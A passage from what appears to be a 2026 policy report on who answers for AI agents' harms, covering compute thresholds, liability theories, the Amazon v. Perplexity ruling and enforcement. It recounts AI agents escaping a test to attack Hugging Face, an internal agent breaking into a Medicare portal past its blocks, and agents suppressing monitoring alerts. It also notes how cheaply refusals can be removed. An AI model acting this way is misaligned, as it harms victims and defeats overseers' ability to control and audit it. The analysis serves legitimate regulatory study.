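| Offence like structuring | A purpose of evading a rule | Present, though hard to prove | Absent |
| Aggregation rule | One party that sees all the parts, and a way to add them up | No single party if he uses several providers | One company may hold the logs, but the tasks have no total |
| Conspiracy | An agreement between at least two people | Absent if he uses only software | Absent |
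| Innocent agent | A person who knows the whole plan and sets it in motion | Present | Absent |

In cases like the importer's, a legislature could treat all the sub-agents working on one instruction as a single agent. Whoever ran them would have to keep their logs together, and any test for dangerous behaviour would apply to the sub-agents as a group. This approach needs no guilty person, and splitting a job into more parts wouldn't change the result. It fails if different companies run the parts and none knows what the others are doing.

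### Adding up training

Training compute is more like cash, because it can be added up. A developer that trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations this year and adds 5 × 10²⁴ next year has used 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) treats all of a provider's later development, including work that others do on its behalf, as part of the same model. The provider must estimate the total before the main training run, keep monitoring it afterwards, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold.

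Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) treats the figure less strictly, as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment of whether the model has changed significantly. A company that exceeds the one-third threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

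A modifier gains little by not knowing how much compute the original model used. According to the law firm Freshfields, when that figure is unknown, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the original had used 5 × 10²⁶, a modifier who knew this could have used fifty times as much compute before reaching a third of the original's total.

California's SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and other later training towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it applies only to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computation on the model. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, but neither company has used enough to count as a frontier developer in California. In Europe, the original company has systemic-risk duties,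 but the second would usually have none because it added only 31% of the original compute. If it had added 3 × 10²⁵, or 37.5%, it would have those duties too.

The one-third rule measures the compute used to modify a model, which may be a poor guide to the modification's effect. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Removing a model's refusals also takes little compute. The Commission set a high limit so that most businesses could adapt a model without becoming its provider.

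The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems depends instead on the result of a modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that someone who modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its new provider. The importer, for example, might become one by using its agent to rank job applicants. This can happen however little computation the change takes, but the rule is less useful for general agents because their intended purpose can be hard to determine.

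Compute totals are especially misleading for *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers. A recital in the AI Act counts the computation used to generate training text. But generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters can generate a trillion tokens with about 8 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly 2% of what Meta used to train its Llama model of similar size. The small model may gain a lot of ability while its compute total barely rises.

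A legislature can deal with this by basing a rule on which model a new one came from. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Such a rule depends on a record of where the training text came from. The developer has that record but may not want to share it, and the owner of the larger model may have seen only a large number of ordinary questions.

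### How long a threshold delays access

Someone who wants to avoid a leading closed model's safeguards can also wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Users can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the model's developer can't monitor all users or ban them from using it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models. It compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 with the models that had led earlier. On average, open models were four months behind. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up if the older leader was not significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months.

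The figures for hacking are a little longer:

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, models released up to June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. All these numbers are uncertain. The forum post *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also notes that closed laboratories don't always release their best models, which would make the true gap longer. AISI's estimate may overstate the gap, because AISI didn't try very hard to get the best results out of the open models.

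A lag of four to seven months is short, but it gives defenders time to find and fix some of the flaws that a new model can exploit. If the same lag held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, an open model with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in April. Defenders may not benefit fully from the lag. Epoch AI reported in October that an open model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

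Restricting the strongest models keeps some abilities out of general reach for a while. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Uren (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that the progress of open models means the dispute over restricting Anthropic's Mythos no longer matters.

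The law causes only part of the delay, though, because most leading laboratories would keep their weights private for commercial reasons anyway. For them, a threshold mainly adds safeguards during the months when nobody else has an equally capable model.

The model that catches up may also be below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though it calls this figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released six and a half months later, used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly 1/86 as much. The two models have almost the same score for general capability. Grok 4 is above the American and European thresholds and Kimi K2.5 is below both, so a customer who switched from Grok 4 to Kimi K2.5 would have lost little capability and avoided every compute trigger described so far.

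### The privacy cost of joining the parts

Somebody would have to link the swindler's requests across accounts and providers to recognise his project before he defrauds anyone. Banks do something similar with money. They identify their customers, file more than 20 million cash reports a year, and may share suspicions about money laundering with each other. But a cash report contains little more than a name, an account and an amount. Linked AI requests could reveal much more, because people ask AI systems about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and an agent may also have access to their email.

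Such a search would mostly find innocent people. Suppose 100 million people use AI agents and 1,000 of them are each dividing up a harmful project. A monitoring system that flags 99% of those 1,000 and only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 guilty people and about 100,000 innocent ones. Investigators would have to read the private requests of about a hundred innocent people for each guilty person they found.

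American constitutional law gives users uncertain protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records their bank holds. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to extend that reasoning to a phone company's records of where a customer had been, because those records revealed so much about his life. Conversations with an AI system seem closer to the location records, but neither case settles whether they are protected.

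Keeping logs for later is less intrusive than reading them all, though it also affects bystanders. Krook cites the New York Times's copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI as precedent for preserving a suspected criminal's chat logs. In that suit, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those of users with no part in the dispute.

Congress has taken a narrower approach to child sexual abuse material. Online services must report such material when they learn of it, but the statute expressly doesn't require them to search for it. A similar rule for AI would require a provider to report a dangerous project only after recognising it. The rule would leave most users unaffected, but it would miss any project whose parts never appeared together in one company's records.

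Wider monitoring would also drive some people away from the providers that do it. AISI lists private hosting among the benefits of open-weight models, because no data returns to the company that made the model. Hospitals, law firms and criminals all have good reasons to want that privacy. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best systems from no more than a year earlier. The longer someone can delay a divided project, the more of it they can run at home, where the only way to see the parts together is to search their computer.

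## Who should carry the duty: developer, deployer or user

A law that requires someone to keep an agent's logs, test its behaviour or pay for the damage it causes must specify who. Suppose the furniture importer rents its agent from a start-up, which built it on a large laboratory's model. The laboratory is the developer, the start-up is the deployer and the importer is the user. Each has a reasonable excuse for the break-in. The laboratory had never heard of the supplier, the start-up didn't train the model, and the importer asked only for a table.

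### Four tests and three cases

Arguments over responsibility mostly depend on who could have prevented the harm, who knew of the danger, who benefits from the activity and who can pay. The table applies these criteria to a trader who orders his agent to break into a rival's server, to the importer, and to a laboratory whose agents escape from its own test.

| Test | The trader's order | The importer's table | The laboratory's test |
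|---|---|---|---|
| Who can prevent the harm? | The trader, and to some extent the developer | Mostly the developer and the deployer | The developer |
| Who knows of the danger? | The trader knows the plan, and the developer knows what the agent can do | The developer, if it has tested the agent | The developer |
| Who benefits? | The trader, and the companies he pays | All three | The developer |
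| Who can pay? | Often only the companies | The developer, and perhaps the others if the loss is small | The developer, up to what it is worth |

The trader should clearly be liable for the break-in he ordered, but he may have no money. If the developer had to pay whenever a criminal couldn't, it would in effect insure its customers' crimes, and honest customers would pay higher prices as a result. Ng's comparison with the maker of electric motors works best in this case.

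The importer's case is harder, because all three parties could have done something. Suppose 50,000 businesses use the laboratory's model through 100 start-ups. The laboratory could train the model to ask before using a password it finds, at a cost of $2 million. Each start-up could instead block unfamiliar logins for $100,000, or $10 million in total. If every business paid an employee $1,500 a year to review its agent's logins, that would cost $75 million a year. With these invented numbers, the laboratory is what the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider", and many economists would make it pay for that reason. But a start-up's block may be more reliable, since it works whatever the model does, and only the importer knows which suppliers have given it permission to log in.

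Watching the agent is a poor substitute for these precautions, because people can't keep up with it. Kolt (2026) adds that its decisions may be impossible to interpret.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy a model if their choices contributed to the harm. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that whoever deploys the model should bear full responsibility, because a single responsible party will spend money on reducing harm instead of on paperwork that makes it look blameless. In the importer's case, that would give the start-up a strong reason to demand a safer model from the laboratory, if it had enough bargaining power to get one.

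### Amazon v. Perplexity

An American appeals court has had to decide which party performs an agent's acts, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When someone asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store, and Perplexity declined to label the Assistant in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California law in November 2025, and a district court granted it a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

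On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

1. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers never do so directly.
2. The user therefore "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.
3. The Assistant cannot be the one who accesses them, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" does so, and that means a person. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
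4. The CFAA is also a criminal statute, so courts should resolve doubts against liability. Amazon's reading might have made criminals of users who helped Perplexity in.

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two statutes on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not consider whether the access was unauthorised, and left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be accessing a website. The court also left open tort claims, which are civil claims for wrongs such as negligence. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service.

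Much therefore depends on where the software runs. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own servers, the user would see the same result, but Perplexity's computers, rather than the user's, would communicate with Amazon. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, expects courts to look closely at what a provider does to help its users, with inconsistent results and high legal costs.

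The litigation has since moved towards those details. In September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another Amazon bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that a judge had dropped part of the suit but let Amazon's claims about iPhones and iPads proceed.

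Perplexity's users had asked the Assistant to go to Amazon, whereas nobody at the importer asked its agent to log in to the supplier's system. If the agent runs on the importer's own computers, the court's reasoning suggests that the importer accessed the supplier's system, because the agent was its tool. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and the importer did not intend it. The start-up and the laboratory may not have accessed anything. The supplier has suffered a break-in, but none of the three parties has committed the offence.

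The reasoning helps OpenAI less, because its agents did not reach Hugging Face through a customer's browser and OpenAI was both the user and the developer. Even if a court found that OpenAI had accessed Hugging Face's computers, the court could still acquit the company because nobody at OpenAI intended the access.

### Negligence and what a developer can foresee

The supplier could instead sue for negligence. It would have to show that a defendant owed it a duty of care and, by failing to take reasonable care, caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Courts don't usually require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. A laboratory that knows its agents sometimes use passwords they find can foresee unauthorised logins, even if it has never heard of this supplier. The importer can hardly foresee a first break-in. A user's deliberate crime may relieve the developer of liability,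 though usually not if the developer should have foreseen it and guarded against it.

Carelessness is harder to prove. Weil thinks Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI acted unreasonably in relaxing the models' safeguards. But OpenAI did so to measure what a less restricted model could do, which is a respectable reason. Lior is more optimistic about evidence. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without examining the software. The inference is weaker for an escaped agent, because nobody yet knows how often agents escape from a carefully designed test.

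Negligence law rewards precautions, but *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* warns that it can also discourage companies from testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan have the same worry about rules based on measured danger. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, sets out to answer Frazier's broader objection that it is premature to rely on existing tort law while the norms for AI are still forming. However, courts applied negligence to railways and cars before either had settled standards, and their decisions helped create those standards.

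### Defective products

Under product liability, a victim generally does not have to prove carelessness. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists the three kinds of defect that American law recognises: design, manufacturing and warnings. Anyone harmed by a defective product can sue any company in the supply chain. The harmed supplier could therefore argue that an agent that uses stolen or mislaid passwords has a defective design, and sue the start-up, the laboratory or both.

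A product liability claim would face several obstacles. Courts disagree about whether software is a product, particularly when a company provides it as an online service. Many courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative, which brings back much of the dispute over reasonable care. Product liability also mainly covers injury and property damage, so it may not cover the cost of investigating a break-in. The new European directive makes software a product, but only individuals can claim under it, which excludes both the supplier and Hugging Face. And if an agent escapes from an internal test, there may be no product, since the developer hasn't sold anything.

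Herbosch's view that existing law can handle agents is more convincing when an agent deletes a family's photographs than when one breaks into a company. Even in the family's case, though, evidence that a company sold a better agent for the same price would be useful.

### Treating the agent as an employee

Vicarious liability, the rule that an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit at work, doesn't apply to AI agents, because they have no legal duties of their own to breach. According to Weil, if the law gave them such duties, a company would probably be liable when its agent broke the law while trying to complete its assigned task. The company probably wouldn't be liable if the agent did so to pursue a goal that it acquired in training and that nobody intended.

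He compares this to a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The importer's agent resembles the first bouncer because it used the password to finish its table. If it had instead copied itself onto the supplier's server so that nobody could switch it off, it would resemble the second.

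Weil put the Hugging Face attack in the first category because the models were pursuing a high score on OpenAI's test. METR's later finding that the agents joined the attack partly to help the whole group makes this classification less certain, since no agent's task included helping the others.

The rule would also perversely deny a vicarious claim to the victims of an agent that pursues its own agenda, even though such an agent is more alarming than one that goes too far in trying to finish a table. A court would also have to decide who employed the importer's agent. When one company lends an employee to another, American courts mostly look at who controlled the work. The importer controlled the task, but the laboratory and the start-up had far more influence over the methods.

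### Wild animals and explosives

Weil's main proposal avoids these difficulties by making developers strictly liable, like the keeper of a tiger. The law treats blasting and crop dusting the same way because they remain dangerous even when people take care. OpenAI had instructed its models not to act like this, trained them to obey and isolated the test, and they still broke out. Weil argues that strict liability is meant for substantial risks that remain despite reasonable precautions. Porcaro makes a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026).

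A court might not agree without help from the legislature. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Training a frontier model is certainly uncommon, but the attack on Hugging Face caused no physical harm. An office agent that books travel is neither especially dangerous nor uncommon, so the category would need a boundary, which the legislature might well draw with a capability-based trigger.

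The Rhode Island bill that compares an AI system's conduct with a human's, and a similar one in New York, would apply strict liability only as a last resort. As Weil describes them, they would hold the developer liable however careful it had been, but only if neither the user nor any company that had modified or built on the model had intended the conduct or been negligent. The trader would be liable for his own order. The laboratory would pay for the importer's first break-in unless the start-up or the importer had been negligent. This arrangement is sensible, but it gives the laboratory a reason to blame its customers, and the supplier might have to wait for compensation while they argued.

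Strict liability doesn't help much when the damage exceeds what the developer is worth. Weil would require insurance, and for risks too large to insure, he wants courts to add punitive damages to smaller cases. Suppose a test has a 2% chance of causing a break-in that costs $5 million, and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. The catastrophe's expected cost is $500,000 per test. No court could collect $500 billion, but it can make the developer pay after an ordinary break-in, which happens in 2% of tests. To charge $500,000 per test on average, it would have to award:

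$500,000 ÷ 0.02 = $25 million

This would be on top of the $5 million in compensation, and would give the developer a financial reason to worry about the catastrophe as well as the break-in. But nobody knows the probability of such a catastrophe, and juries would hear wildly different estimates. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so the defendant's state of mind would matter again. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of $25 million is five times the compensation in this example, but it would be fifty times if the break-in had cost only $500,000.

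### Statutes and contracts

The EU's AI Act divides duties by role and gives most of them to the provider. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider will have to assess risks, prepare technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. A deployer will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and report serious incidents. People who use an agent privately are not deployers and have none of these duties.

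In the importer's case, the laboratory provides the model, the start-up provides the system and the importer is the deployer. This division broadly matches the harms each party can prevent, but the heaviest duties apply only if the system is high-risk, and a purchasing agent generally isn't. The rules on models matter more for a laboratory's own tests. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The title suggests some doubt about whether the Act required the report.

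California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". According to Baker Botts, the statute took effect on 1 January 2026.

AB 316 removes a defence but creates no new liability. The supplier would still have to prove negligence or a defect. The statute expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability and, according to the legislation database AGORA, about the comparative fault of others. The laboratory couldn't tell a jury that it isn't responsible because the agent did it, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do and that the importer gave it too much freedom. These arguments may sound like the one the legislature banned, but they are an improvement because they require evidence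 about what people knew and did.

Companies also divide responsibility by contract, usually in favour of whoever writes it. An AI supplier's standard terms often make business customers solely responsible for their use of its service and limit the supplier's own liability to about a year's fees. Suppose the importer pays the start-up $6,000 a year, and a court orders the importer to pay the furniture supplier $200,000. Under such terms, the importer could recover at most $6,000 from the start-up, even though the start-up was better able to prevent the break-in.

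The furniture supplier never signed that contract, so the contract can't stop it from suing the start-up or the laboratory. But the terms may require the importer to reimburse them if the supplier sues. Such a clause is worth little if the importer is nearly bankrupt, and California law doesn't let a company use a contract to excuse itself from its own fraud or wilful injury. Otherwise, contracts can return much of the cost to the party with the least control over the agent, even if the legislature meant another party to bear it.

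Website owners use contracts against users too. When Meta's Muse agent began shopping on Amazon in September 2026, Amazon blocked it and displayed a notice that access by an unauthorised agent broke the conditions to which "our customers have agreed". A shopper could therefore be the only person in breach, even without having read either company's terms.

### Somebody whom the law can find

Under all these theories, the victim must be able to identify a defendant. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without discovering whose model had attacked the company, and found out only when OpenAI came forward.

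The economist Shruti Rajagopalan thinks the difficulty of identifying a human in charge of an AI agent matters more than whether the agent should be a legal person. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she writes that the law has treated non-human things as persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers. But these have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. New Zealand's Whanganui River, for example, has two people who speak for it. An AI agent can act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in charge.

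Rajagopalan sorts agents into those that one firm both builds and deploys, those with a separate but known developer and deployer, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. She applies agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability to each group. All five fail for the third group. Making such an agent a legal person would not help, because it would have no representative or money, and there would be no mechanism for stopping it.

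She instead proposes six requirements borrowed from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. They are registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's life and a power to suspend the agent. For the importer's agent, this might mean a registration number that it shows to every website it visits, an insurer linked to that number and an official who can withdraw it. The supplier could look up the number after the break-in.

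Criminals would not register their agents, and an agent that escaped from a test might not show its number. Websites could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, as airports can refuse unregistered aircraft, but that would not stop an agent that had already bypassed the login page. Honest companies also have reason to avoid identifying their agents, because a shop that recognises an agent can block it. Perplexity declined to label its Assistant, and Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself either. A registration law would probably have to limit when websites could turn registered agents away, or the companies with the most popular agents would resist it.

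Rajagopalan's scheme would also not settle who should pay in the importer's case, since everyone involved is easy to find. It needs to be combined with one of the liability rules above.

### From the trigger to the party

The choice of trigger often decides who carries the duty, even if the legislature never debated that question. An intent-based trigger puts the duty on whoever formed the intent, which for an agent is usually the user who gave the order. A rule on hiring or medical diagnosis falls on the business that uses the software. Compute thresholds and tests for dangerous abilities fall on the developer, because nobody else can count the operations or run the tests before release. A developer that argues for regulating uses is therefore also arguing that its customers should carry the duty, while a hospital that wants rules on models is arguing that developers should carry it.

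An autonomy trigger places the duty on the developer if it depends on what an agent is able to do unsupervised. If it depends instead on the setting in which the agent runs, the duty falls on whoever chose that setting, perhaps a clerk who clicked "don't ask again" on a permission prompt.

A legislature can override this tendency. AB 316 applies to developers, modifiers and users, and the AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers answer for what they knew about an agent's hacking abilities. But a trigger can also leave nobody responsible. Weil points out that most existing and proposed AI rules begin to apply when a company releases a model to others. A laboratory that runs agents only for itself has no deployer or outside user, so a rule that starts at release gives nobody a duty until it is too late. Weil would require liability insurance from a model's first internal use, and perhaps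 from earlier in its development.

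## Whether either trigger can be enforced

To enforce a law, officials must discover the fact that triggers it, prove it, and impose a sanction that changes people's behavior. With an intent-based rule, discovery usually begins when a victim notices harm. But when an AI agent broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026, the agency that ran the portal noticed nothing.

### The Medicare portal

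OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

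This happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. The table uses Australian dates.

| Event | Date | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
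| They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of the break-in | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, and it was looking only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a review of its past runs. It then waited four weeks before emailing a public inbox for security tips. Once OpenAI had written to it, Services Australia took only five days to confirm the flaw and close the portal.

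Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It is unclear how many had already noticed the incidents themselves. An agent that copies data leaves the original in place, so the data's owner has little reason to investigate. The furniture supplier would be even less likely to notice a break-in, because the importer's agent logged in with a valid password.

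Australia was still considering in October whether the Medicare break-in had violated its laws. Its main offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, so a prosecutor would face much the same difficulty as under the CFAA. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal's blocks had been telling the agent "no". Such blocks would be good evidence that a human intruder knew the access was unauthorised, but no OpenAI employee is known to have seen them at the time.

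A duty to notify the victim would be much easier to enforce. OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident by 12 August, so a prosecutor could establish what the company knew and when. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

### From the agent to a person

Even a victim who notices an attack may not know whose agent carried it out, as Hugging Face's investigators found. The victim's server logs the requests it receives, but the log may identify the sender only by a network address belonging to a cloud company with thousands of customers. The agent's operator has the rest of the evidence, a log of what the agent did and which instructions it had.

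Comparing the two logs is also a way to check a company's account of its own incident. Services Australia searched its records to make sure the agent had done no more than OpenAI admitted.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to an identified person or company, checks the agent's actions against legal rules as it works, and provides a way to revoke its authority. The proposal still needs empirical testing, and participants outside the system remain a problem, as they do for Rajagopalan's registration scheme.

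A registration number might still have helped in the Medicare case. The agent could have left its number in the portal's logs when it first asked for statistics, even if it stopped showing the number before exploiting the flaw. The logs would then have given investigators a lead, but only if somebody had noticed the break-in and checked them.

A log also has to be kept until someone needs it. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it might have found nothing in August. Agents must be unable to alter the log, too. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

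Reading the logs is expensive as well. OpenAI said in autumn 2026 that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, using around 7,000 specialised processors. A start-up couldn't afford that, although it would have far fewer runs to search.

Enforcing either trigger depends on these records. A prosecutor needs them to find out who instructed an agent and what that person learned afterwards, and a regulator enforcing a capability-based rule needs them to find out whether the required safeguards were working.

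### Models that never leave the company

A regulator can enforce a capability-based rule before anyone is harmed, but only if it knows that a covered model exists. This is easy to find out when a company sells access to the model, but much harder when the company uses it only internally, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Cloud companies could report customers who train large models, but that wouldn't reveal a model trained in a laboratory's own data centre. Regulators therefore depend heavily on what developers report about themselves.

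California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send the summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release, but they could also arrive long after an attack has ended. The Hugging Face attack lasted less than three days.

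Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the statute doesn't define "discover". The word could refer to the moment a monitoring system records an intrusion or the day an employee understands it.

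If a 15-day reporting duty had applied to the Medicare break-in and the period had begun on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed. SB 53 probably didn't require a report, because nobody was hurt. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round safety controls, but only with evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk. Those cases might include an agent that suppresses monitoring alerts.

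Developers have an interest in how much they disclose. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026). The larger figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. On these figures, a regulator that relied on public disclosures would have known of only about a third of the incidents.

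### Independent audits in California

California plans to rely less on developers' own accounts. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to carry out both laws faster, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

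These laws make qualified auditors easier to find, but frontier developers are not yet required to use them. On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Some of these measures would restore parts of SB 1047. Newsom has suggested he might call a special legislative session, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

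An auditor with access to a laboratory could check whether its tests for dangerous abilities were hard enough and whether its containment worked. Reading a sample of transcripts would be less useful, because serious incidents are rare. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 test runs. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had this chance of finding at least one of the six:

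1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)⁶ ≈ 4%

To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000 runs. An audit therefore needs either software that can search the whole record or a direct attempt to break the containment.

Auditors may also be lenient if they depend on the company for fees or access. AB 1405's independence standards could reduce this problem, but the law also needs to specify what the auditor must examine. METR agreed to leave the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards out of its investigation. A company shouldn't be able to negotiate such a limit in a compulsory audit.

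### The EU's first four months

The EU can now inspect models itself. In May 2026 it still needed companies to grant it access voluntarily, and after four or five meetings with Anthropic, the European Commission couldn't say whether it would get access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

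The AI Office can also interview a company's staff and cut off its access to the EU market, according to the Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, enough to influence a large laboratory.

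By early December the AI Office appeared to have used only the mildest of these powers:

| Power | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
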